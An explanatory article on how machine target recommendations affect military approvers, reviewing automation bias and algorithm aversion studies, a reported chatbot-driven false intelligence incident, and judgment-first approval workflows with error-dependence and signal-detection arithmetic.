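# Making weapon operators judge a target before they see the machine's recommendation

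## The approver's task and how a machine recommendation changes it

Militaries increasingly use software to find and rank targets, while a person accepts or rejects each proposed strike before anyone fires. That person, the approver, is usually a commander or an officer acting on a commander's authority. Software that detects, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person is a decision-support system, and its label, rank or advice on a particular target is a machine recommendation.

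Commanders and lawyers count on the approver to catch the software's mistakes, but a person who has already seen an answer looks at the evidence differently from one who has not. Several designs are meant to protect the approver's judgment from this effect. One reverses the usual order, so that the approver records a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation.

### From detection to engagement

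Armed forces divide the work of a strike differently, but it passes through roughly six steps. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck beside a warehouse. This step, detection, establishes only that something is there.

The next step is identification, in which an analyst works out what the truck is and whether the law permits an attack on it. The laws of war allow attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. If the analyst concludes that the truck is a rocket launcher, the intelligence staff nominates it, meaning they add it to a list of proposed targets with its location, the evidence and the reason for striking it.

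A military lawyer then checks the nomination against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Other specialists estimate how many civilians the chosen weapon would probably kill or injure, and look for hospitals, schools and other protected sites nearby. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Using these assessments, the approver accepts the target, rejects it or asks for more information. In the last step, engagement, a crew fires, ideally after checking that the truck is still there and that nobody has walked up to it. The whole sequence can take days for a fixed building and minutes for a moving vehicle.

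A decision-support system can be used at any point before approval. Image-recognition software can label the truck, a ranking tool can move it up the list, a language model can draft the nomination, and another program can estimate casualties. AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment'*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes part of the American process. Analysts at two US intelligence agencies study imagery and build a target database with a program called Maven Smart System. Maven and other AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, generate the target list. A former senior defense official described years of analysis and "layers of oversight" behind the database. According to the same account, however, an entry might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike.

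The approver works at the end of a long chain. A typical screen might show a point on a map, a still image or short clip, the label "rocket launcher", perhaps a score for the software's confidence, and a page of text with the casualty estimate. The hours of video and the original intercepts are further down, and the approver may not be able to open them. An error from an early step looks like a settled fact by the time it reaches the approver. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note that one of those targets was a school. Other press reports blame intelligence failures rather than the software, but the approver's problem is much the same either way. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.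 He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades, so much that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. In severe cases, people keep following its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The bias causes two kinds of error.

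An error of commission means following wrong advice. For example, the software labels the truck a rocket launcher, and the approver accepts the label even though the video shows a water tanker. Kahn and colleagues give a civilian example of an institution making this error. The UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People in charge accepted the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters had stolen money over the possibility that the system was wrong.

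An approver makes an error of omission by missing something the machine failed to flag. The software may correctly mark the truck but give no warning that a family has moved into the warehouse next door, and the approver does not check the warehouse. A real example is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not intervene.

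Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting correct machine advice. An approver who has seen the software mistake two tractors for launchers may later reject a real launcher. The harm is easy to overlook because a rejected target is not struck, but the launcher may go on to fire. Kahn and colleagues find both faults in US air defence, with a bias toward the system in the Army's management of its Patriot missiles and a bias toward the human in the Navy's use of its Aegis combat system.

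Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees or gives on their final answer. Suppose the software estimates three civilians near a truck. The approver thinks this is low and settles on five, but would have counted twelve from the imagery without seeing the estimate. The estimate influenced the approver's count, even though they rejected it and may feel independent of it. People also anchor on their own first answers, so an approver who is asked to commit early can stick to a hasty judgment despite good advice.

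### What happens when the advice is wrong

Some of the clearest evidence on automation bias comes from radiology, because researchers can later establish which images showed cancer. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it and made some of its suggestions wrong on purpose.

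*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment alongside a study that tracked readers' eye movements, and reports that accuracy fell sharply both when the suggestion was incorrect and when the software missed a cancer. Professional readers therefore made errors of both commission and omission. Dratsch and colleagues set the error rate in their simulation high to get enough wrong suggestions to study, so the experiment measures how wrong advice affects a reader but not how often a working system would give it. Sánchez classes results from single simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing.

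The evidence also does not show that people do better without the machine. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. But in a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis from written cases, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Algorithm aversion or poor questions to the model could explain part of the gap between the physicians with access and the model alone. In another trial, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice, which suggests that telling approvers about automation bias will not be enough to prevent it.

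### The ship in the Middle East

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a machine error nearly led to a US military operation. An intelligence report circulated across the military with the false finding that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the case for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

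According to CNN's account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the finding came from a chatbot that an analyst at a special operations command had asked to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Four sources told CNN that US forces moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

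Unnamed officials caught the error shortly before the operation, when they examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot. They did not go ahead. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The whole account rests on anonymous sources, and the other outlets repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that had supplied the underlying information, did not respond to CNN's questions.

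The planned operation was a boarding rather than a strike, but the officials deciding on it were in an approver's position, and the machine recommendation they received was not identified as one. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating a report in the standard format as reliable. Asking those officials to judge the case before they saw the machine's answer would have achieved nothing, because the evidence already contained that answer. A judgment-first procedure depends on someone knowing, and recording, where in the chain a machine has contributed. The military does not seem to have settled this. Officials familiar with the government's various AI systems told CNN that no single standard exists for checking what those systems produce.

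### Measuring engagement

When approvers are required to be "cognitively engaged", it is hard to tell whether they are, because the signature on an approval looks the same after two seconds of thought as after ten minutes. Four things can be measured, and some are much more useful than others.

The simplest measure of whether an approver examined a nomination is how long it stayed open before the decision, which software can log. A two-second decision rules out serious examination, but a two-minute decision is weak evidence of it, since the approver may have been on the phone.

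Logs can also record whether the approver opened the raw evidence, such as the full video or the original intercept, and in a laboratory an eye tracker can show where the approver looked. This is better because it separates checking the target from checking a summary of it. An approver who lacks the relevant evidence will not find a mistake by thinking harder about the machine's label. Sánchez similarly notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to wrong diagnoses about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent benefits.

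The most informative measure is how often the approver rejects wrong recommendations, considered alongside how often they reject correct ones. Two approvers might each receive 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each reject 20. The first rejects 16 of the wrong ones and 4 of the correct ones. The second rejects 2 of the wrong ones and 18 of the correct ones. Both have an override rate of 10%, and a supervisor who looked only at that figure would think them equally vigilant. But the first approver caught 80% of the wrong recommendations while rejecting about 2% of the correct ones. The second rejected 10% of each, as would be expected from someone rejecting targets at random.

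An approver's errors therefore have two parts:

total error rate = (share of advice that is wrong × rate of accepting wrong advice) + (share of advice that is correct × rate of rejecting correct advice)

The first part of the sum is the harm from following wrong advice, and the second is the harm from algorithm aversion. In 200 cases, the first approver wrongly accepts 4 recommendations and wrongly rejects 4, an error rate of 4%. The second wrongly accepts 18 and wrongly rejects 18, an error rate of 18%. Accepting every recommendation without looking would have produced 20 errors, or 10%, so the second approver is worse than no approver. The two kinds of error are not equally grave, and a military that fears killing civilians more than losing a target would give the first part more weight.

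The fourth measure is whether the approver had good reasons for an override. An approver may reject a target and be right by luck, so a reviewer has to check whether the stated reason refers to something in the evidence, such as the tank on the truck's bed or a child in the frame.

These last two measures are hard to use outside a laboratory or an exercise because they require knowing what the target really was. Commanders often never learn what a rejected target was, and they may learn late, or never, that approving a target was a mistake.

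### Five families of design

In a judgment-first workflow, the approver examines the evidence and records a judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. Its main purpose is to reduce anchoring on the machine. Cognitive forcing functions keep the order of work the same but add a step that makes the approver think before accepting advice, such as a compulsory delay or a written reason. People can learn to get past such steps without thinking. When Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added alerts and checks to keep drivers attentive, users could ignore some of the new safety features, and Kahn and colleagues judged that the effect of the changes was unclear.

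Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the machine and the person according to workload, performance or events, partly to keep the approver from becoming a passive monitor. Some versions insert test targets whose true identity the designers know, which would also provide the missing ground truth for measuring detection.

The remaining two families add people. Under a two-person check, two people must each verify the decision before it takes effect. A mandated dissent role requires one staff member to argue against the proposed strike, whatever that person believes. The value of a second person depends on error dependence, the degree to which two judges err on the same cases. If two approvers each miss one wrong recommendation in five and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same one in 25. If both look at the same label on the same screen and trust it for the same reason, both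 will miss close to one in five.

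## Whether soldiers over-trust or under-trust machine target advice

Most designs for protecting the approver's judgment start from the assumption that approvers defer to the machine too readily. The mammogram experiment supports that assumption for radiologists, but only a few researchers have tested it on military personnel, and their results are mixed. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software rather than people. Australian officer cadets behaved much the same with or without machine labels on the screen.

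### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians. The cadets, from a compulsory international relations course, took the survey in May 2025 for a tiny amount of course credit. Of those invited, 45% completed it.

The civilians came from a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. To match the cadets, Kahn and her co-authors kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university. The 2024 study found that automation bias was worse among people who knew a little about AI than among those who knew a lot. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

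Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. The two differed in three features, which were the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each test round, and the aircraft was partly hidden. In the hardest rounds, the researchers hid one of the three features completely.

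Participants first gave their own answer. A teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification. Participants also learned whether this teammate had been tested extensively or was still being tested. They then saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and no chance to revise.

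Kahn and colleagues counted a case of automation bias whenever a participant switched to a wrong answer from the AI. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made this error in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

The paper's statistical model gives higher figures, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, because it covers only the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. The 3.9% is 20 out of all 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in half of those. As a share of the other 258, 20 is about 8%. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an approver because they show how often people follow the machine when it is wrong. The gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI.

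### What the 44% figure for algorithm aversion counts

Kahn and her co-authors also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. The cadets' figure is mostly a result of how the researchers counted. Taken at face value, it would mean that cadets rejected good advice more than eleven times as often as they accepted bad advice. The researchers call these two errors distinct problems that may need different remedies, which is probably right.

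Their coding counts participants as following advice only if they switch to it, and as rejecting it otherwise. If a cadet correctly calls an aircraft friendly, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer, the cadet is counted as rejecting correct advice. The coding has a similar flaw when a participant starts with a wrong answer and the AI wrongly confirms it, because the participant is then counted as correctly rejecting the advice.

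Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would have removed these cases. But they seem not to have applied this filter. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper reports 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted the first answer only about half the time, so the filter would have left around 260 rounds. The civilian total fits the same pattern.

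| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of wrong-advice rounds | about 8% | about 18% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| The same, as a share of correct-advice rounds | about 89% | about 90% |

Nobody would expect cadets to throw away 89% of correct advice. The figure makes sense if most of them already had the right answer.

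The cadets' 77% average in the practice rounds allows a rough estimate of real refusals. If their first answers were as good in the easier test rounds, they were already right in about 199 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. In the other 59 they were wrong at first, and they switched to the AI's answer in 29 and held out in 30, so real refusals come to about 6% of all rounds. If time pressure cut the accuracy of first answers to 65%, the figure is about 12%, which is also far below 44%.

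By the same estimate, the cadets still favored their own answers. They refused the AI's help between half and two thirds of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but gave up their own answer in only 10 to 12% of rounds when they were right and it was wrong.

Sticking to a first answer was a sensible policy in this experiment because the advice was wrong half the time. On a two-way question, such advice carries no information, and anyone who does better than chance should ignore it. This complicates the comparison with civilians, who averaged only 52% in the practice rounds. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own guess. The model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict automation bias, but they come from five untimed rounds and are a crude measure of skill.

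Matching could not remove all the differences between the groups. The civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots were in common use, and most lived outside the United States. Kahn and colleagues argue that the date hardly matters, because recognizing an aircraft from its outline takes no knowledge of technology. They think West Point's military and AI training probably caused the gap, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A straight-line term could miss the curved pattern found in the 2024 study, but the result does not directly support AI education as the explanation.

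Cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while civilians switched at almost equal rates in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the size of these rates is uncertain, but cadets switched less than civilians in both the tables and the text. The cadets' response to testing suggests that a screen showing how well a system has performed on similar targets could shift a trained approver's trust in a sensible direction.

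The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. It also could not show the effect of answering first, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. Answering first may have lowered the rate of automation bias, and it may also have caused some of the refusals through anchoring. Only experiments that vary the order can separate these effects.

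### Israeli personnel and strikes with high collateral damage

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as a survey experiment in which participants assess target intelligence produced by AI or human analysts.

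*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the claim that approvers become rubber stamps so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

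The abstract describes the result as algorithm aversion, but the experiments compared how willing people were to approve a strike. A lower approval rate is an error only if the target was proper, and when collateral damage is high, hesitation may be what the law requires. If the intelligence was otherwise the same, and human analysts are no more reliable than the software, then at least one group judged badly. The comparison cannot show whether participants were too suspicious of the machine or too trusting of human analysts.

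The finding on explanations also needs careful reading. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and machine sources disappeared. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, this detail was three pieces of source data behind the recommendation. That is closer to evidence for the approver than to an explanation of how an algorithm works.

According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional targets approved are correct. The West Point paper cites research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A test with deliberately wrong recommendations, each backed by convincing source data, would show whether the Israeli result is safe to rely on.

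### Australian cadets and labels that made no difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that comes closer to the act of firing. At the Australian Defence Force Academy, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some had wrong ones.

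The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly, although the cadets had room to improve. In one series of clips, they did much worse when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the reported coefficients are those of an ordinary logit model, correct decisions in the sharper footage fell from about 93% with the rifle to about 29% with the camera, which means most cadets shot someone holding a camera. A correct label should have been most useful in those clips. The reported model estimates one effect of labels across a whole series, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the camera clips.

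The sample was small, and the margins of error leave room for a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which operators are confident in what they can see for themselves. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover an approver reading a page of text about a target several hundred kilometres away.

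### Surveys and combat

The strongest evidence of over-trust in war comes from press reports. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) relays an Israeli intelligence officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on a target nominated by a system called Lavender and feeling like "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes this account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used the system to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

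The two explanations call for different remedies. If approvers stop thinking once they see a machine's recommendation, a better procedure at the screen might help them. If commanders accept targets on weak evidence, approvers are carrying out policy, and a compulsory pause will not change that policy. The West Point paper makes a similar distinction. When standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organization is at fault, and surveys of individuals will not reveal the problem.

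Surveys also leave out several pressures toward over-trust, including the risk of blame, which cadets answering for course credit don't face. As Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out, a commander whose own judgment proves wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the software can claim to have used the best tool available.

A long run of good advice can also lead soldiers to over-trust a machine. The West Point paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the West Point and Australian experiments, the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. A fielded system that is right nine times in ten may make approvers much more complacent, because their own experience gives them a reason to stop checking.

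The surveys also present one target at a time. In the field, the software may determine which targets anyone sees at all, a problem *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes. An approver can scrutinize the highlighted building carefully and never learn about a better target, or an alternative to striking, that the ranking left out.

Combat does not always make operators trust the machine more, though. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer. Algorithm aversion killed civilians in this case because the machine's advice was, in effect, to hold fire. Lower agreement with the machine protects civilians only when the machine proposes a strike.

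The evidence therefore does not show that soldiers generally over-trust or generally under-trust machine advice. Whether they over-trust it seems to depend on how well they can check it, how reliable it has been and what happens to them if they are wrong. The cadets at West Point and in Australia could look at the object itself and relied on what they saw. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could also see the image, but it was hard to judge, and wrong suggestions misled them. People who approve strikes are probably more like the radiologists, especially when they see only a summary, but nobody has tested them under combat workload with errors deliberately added to the advice.

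### What the results imply for the designs

A procedure that only makes people agree with the machine less often helps more in some of these cases than in others. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. An over-trusting approver accepts 90 of the wrong ones and 880 of the 900 correct ones. An averse approver accepts 30 of the wrong ones and 540 of the correct ones. Suppose a new step then makes each approver reject one in ten of the targets they would have accepted, without making them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

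The over-trusting approver accepts 9 fewer wrong targets but also 88 fewer correct ones, or about 10 correct targets lost for every wrong strike prevented. The averse approver accepts 3 fewer wrong targets and 54 fewer correct ones, or 18 lost for each. A command that puts enough weight on civilian lives might accept the first trade. The second is much harder to justify, and it also leads a command to see the safeguard as an obstacle. In both cases the gain would come mainly from a step that helps the approver reject wrong recommendations in particular.

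Warnings that the machine can be wrong could do harm with people like the West Point cadets, whose larger loss came from rejecting correct advice when their own answer was wrong. They would need a prompt to re-examine their answer whenever the machine disagrees. Changing the labels might have no effect on people like the Australian cadets, who would benefit more from a second look at what the stranger was holding.

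The Israeli results suggest adding an extra step where approvers hesitate least. If they already slow down over a machine's target when many civilians are at risk, the step may add little there, and a wrong label could more easily go unnoticed in a routine strike with a low casualty estimate. That estimate may itself come from software, so an approver who relaxes because it is low may unknowingly be trusting a second machine recommendation.

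## How a judgment-first workflow works

The West Point cadets all answered before seeing any advice, so they were already following a simple judgment-first workflow. They had one picture and two possible answers, while an approver has video, intercepted messages, a map and a file that several people and programs have already worked on. Someone has to decide what to hold back from the approver, for how long, and what happens when the approver and the machine disagree.

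### One target from start to finish

In the earlier example of the truck beside the warehouse, image-recognition software has labelled the truck a rocket launcher with a score of 91%, and an analyst has nominated it as a target. Before the file reaches the approver, the system removes the label, the score, the nomination text and any coloured border marking priority. The approver gets the drone video, still images, the intercepts with a plain translation, and a map, each with its date.

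The approver then fills in a short record. They first identify the truck from a list that includes "cannot tell", because an approver who has to pick something will guess and may then defend the guess. They then rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and give their reasons, which should point to something in the evidence, such as "two launch tubes on the bed, video at 14:06". Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, proposes a one-sentence rationale before any strike and would pause the authorization if the approver cannot state one plainly. The approver can also write down how many people seem to be nearby, so that the software's casualty estimate does not become the starting point for their own count.

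The system then locks and timestamps the record, allowing later notes but no changes. Without the lock, an approver who had put 60% on "launcher" could raise it to 90% after seeing that the machine agreed, and nobody could tell afterwards what the approver had thought alone.

The recommendation appears only now, with its score and the part of the image that produced it. If the operator and the machine both answered "launcher", the case passes. That settles what the truck is, but not whether to strike it. Under British targeting doctrine, as Summers (2026) describes it in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a legal adviser answers whether the force could strike the target lawfully, and a policy adviser answers whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a third party whose support is needed for a settlement.

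If the approver's answer differs from the machine's, the team follows a procedure written in advance. Without one, people in a hurry would do whatever was easiest, either deferring to the machine or ignoring it. The approver and the analyst might first identify the detail behind the disagreement, then request whatever would settle it, such as another drone pass from a lower angle. If they cannot get it, a second officer who has seen neither answer judges the original evidence. If the question is still open when time runs out, nobody fires.

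That default is reasonable for a planned strike on a truck, but not for an incoming missile, where waiting can also be fatal. Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence and against drone swarms, but wants to keep the deliberate slowing for strikes where escalation and legality matter most.

The amount of work needed to approve or question a target also matters. Talbert warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve by default. In a judgment-first workflow, if disagreeing with the machine takes twenty minutes and agreeing takes no extra time, approvers will still answer first, but they will learn to record the answer they expect from the machine instead of examining the target.

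Finally, the system logs both judgments, their times, the final decision and the reason for any change of mind. Over some months, a commander can see how often approvers changed their answer after seeing the machine's recommendation, and in which direction. If the truth about a target is learned later, the commander can also see whether the changes were improvements. An ordinary approval log records only the final answer, so a commander can't tell from it whether an approver agreed with the machine or deferred to it.

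### Variants

The truck example uses delayed display, in which the approver eventually sees everything. Under full blinding, the approver never sees the machine's answer, and another officer or a program compares the two judgments. The approver therefore cannot change their judgment to match the machine's, but also cannot learn from the machine when it is right. If the software detects tubes under a tarpaulin and the approver overlooks them, only the comparing officer finds out, and the approver may make the same mistake again.

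Neither arrangement helps if the approver has to find one truck in nine hours of video. A location cue solves this by marking where to look without giving a label or a score. It protects the approver's judgment of what the object is, but it doesn't prevent errors of omission, in which the approver misses something the software didn't mark. If the software draws a box around the truck and none around the family in the warehouse, the cue draws the approver's attention away from the family.

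Talbert proposes showing the recommended label immediately and hiding only the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment. This is easy to add to existing software, and it removes the number that makes a weak label look strong. But the analyst still sees the label, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed the label when it was wrong.

In another arrangement, the staff build the case and decide, and the software then searches for reasons against the decision. Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, added something like this after US missiles hit an Iranian school in February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the new feature rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that would disqualify it. One anonymous person told the newspaper that it had already caught some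 anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

A critic has an advantage over a recommender because the staff have no machine answer to copy while they work. But when it raises no objection, an approver can easily take that as clearance, even though the software may have lacked the data to find a problem. Some US officers apparently trusted Maven in this way before the feature existed. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff had expected Maven to flag stale information, and that it was unclear why.

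A command that cannot blind every case can hide the recommendation in a random sample, perhaps one in ten, and show it in the rest to measure how it affects approvers' judgment. If approvers agree with 50% of wrong recommendations when they see the label and 30% when they do not, the display is doing harm. With 10% of recommendations wrong, a standard statistical test would need about 47 wrong ones in the blind sample to detect that difference reliably, which means 470 blind cases and about 4,700 nominations. In the war with Iran, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 in the first month, so a campaign of that size would provide enough cases. However, the command would not know which recommendations were wrong.

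### What forensic laboratories do

Forensic scientists face the same ordering problem. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI fingerprint examiners matched a blurred print from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An automated database search had returned his print on a list of candidates. Spanish police later matched the blurred print to an Algerian man. The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that once the examiners had seen Mayfield's clear print, they began to find its features in the blurred one.

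Linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and several colleagues proposed in 2015, is meant to prevent this. The examiner first studies only the print from the crime scene and documents its features, then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. The examiner may still revise the first analysis within limits, but must record each change.

A judgment-first workflow has the same structure, with the machine's label in place of the suspect's print. The forensic version is usefully stricter because it controls the order of all the material, not only the last item. A 2021 extension by Dror and Jeff Kukucka ranks each piece of information by its relevance, objectivity and power to bias the examiner. An approver's file ordered this way would start with the video, then add the translated intercepts, the analyst's summary and, last, the old database entry.

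A fingerprint examiner can take a day over a print, but a weapon operator may have to decide before the target drives away. A laboratory can also have a case manager control what the examiner learns from the police, but a targeting staff at war may not have someone to spare for that.

The Mayfield case also shows a problem that judging first cannot fix. A search through millions of prints will turn up the innocent person whose print looks most like the one from the crime scene. Similarly, when software scans thousands of trucks, the water tankers it wrongly nominates will tend to be those with pipes along their sides, which look like launchers to people too. The approver may then make the same mistake as the machine without having seen its label.

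### Why the errors must not overlap

An approver protects people from the software's mistakes only by being right where it is wrong. How often that happens depends on each judge's error rate and on their error dependence:

joint error = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of cases the machine gets wrong and p₂ is the share the approver gets wrong. Their product, p₁p₂, is the share both would get wrong if their errors were unrelated. φ (phi) is the correlation between "the machine is wrong" and "the approver is wrong". It is zero when the errors are unrelated and positive when they coincide more often than they would by chance. Multiplying φ by the square root converts it to a share of cases.

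Suppose the machine errs on 10% of cases and the approver, working alone, errs on 20%. The product of the error rates is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and the square root term is √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.12. With φ = 0, both err on 2% of cases, so the approver accepts 20% of the machine's mistakes. With φ = 0.5, both err on 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, or 8% of cases, so the approver accepts 80% of the machine's mistakes, even though the individual error rates are the same.

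For 100 nominations, 10 of them wrong, the results are as follows.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.25 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations the approver accepts | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong nominations the approver catches | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct nominations the approver rejects | 18 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Share of accepted targets that are wrong | 2.7% | 6.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |

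A command that accepted every nomination unread would strike wrong targets 10% of the time. An approver with φ = 0.5 lowers that only to 9.3%, and one with the highest φ these error rates allow, about 0.67, raises it above 10%. Yet the approver with φ = 0.5 would look better day to day than one with φ = 0, because the team would have 14 disagreements to resolve per 100 nominations instead of 26. A commander who watches only the flow of work will take growing agreement as a sign that the team is settling in.

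A judgment-first workflow addresses only one cause of overlap, which is seeing the recommendation first. The experiments on order measure how well it works. Lookalike targets and shared bad data raise φ whatever the order. So do habits that two people pick up from the same training, which matters for two-person checks.

### How good a person and a machine can be together

The approver must also be able to tell targets from non-targets, because someone who guesses at random will also make errors that are independent of the machine's. Psychologists measure this ability with d′ (d-prime), a number from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise.

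The measure d′ assumes that each truck gives the approver an impression of some strength. Launchers tend to give stronger impressions than other trucks, but the two ranges overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the approver cannot tell launchers from tankers, and at 3 the approver rarely confuses them. d′ equals the share of real targets that the approver accepts minus the share of non-targets accepted by mistake, after each share is converted to a position on the normal curve. An approver who accepts 80% of real targets and 20% of non-targets has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

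The measure separates ability from caution. An approver who starts to demand stronger evidence will accept fewer correct and wrong nominations, and d′ will stay about the same. The measure also reflects the overlap problem. The approver with φ = 0.5 accepts 80% of wrong nominations and about 87% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.27, so this approver can hardly tell correct from wrong among the nominations that reach the desk.

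If two observers are independent and someone combines their impressions in the best possible way, the team's ability is

d′team = √(d′h² + d′m²)

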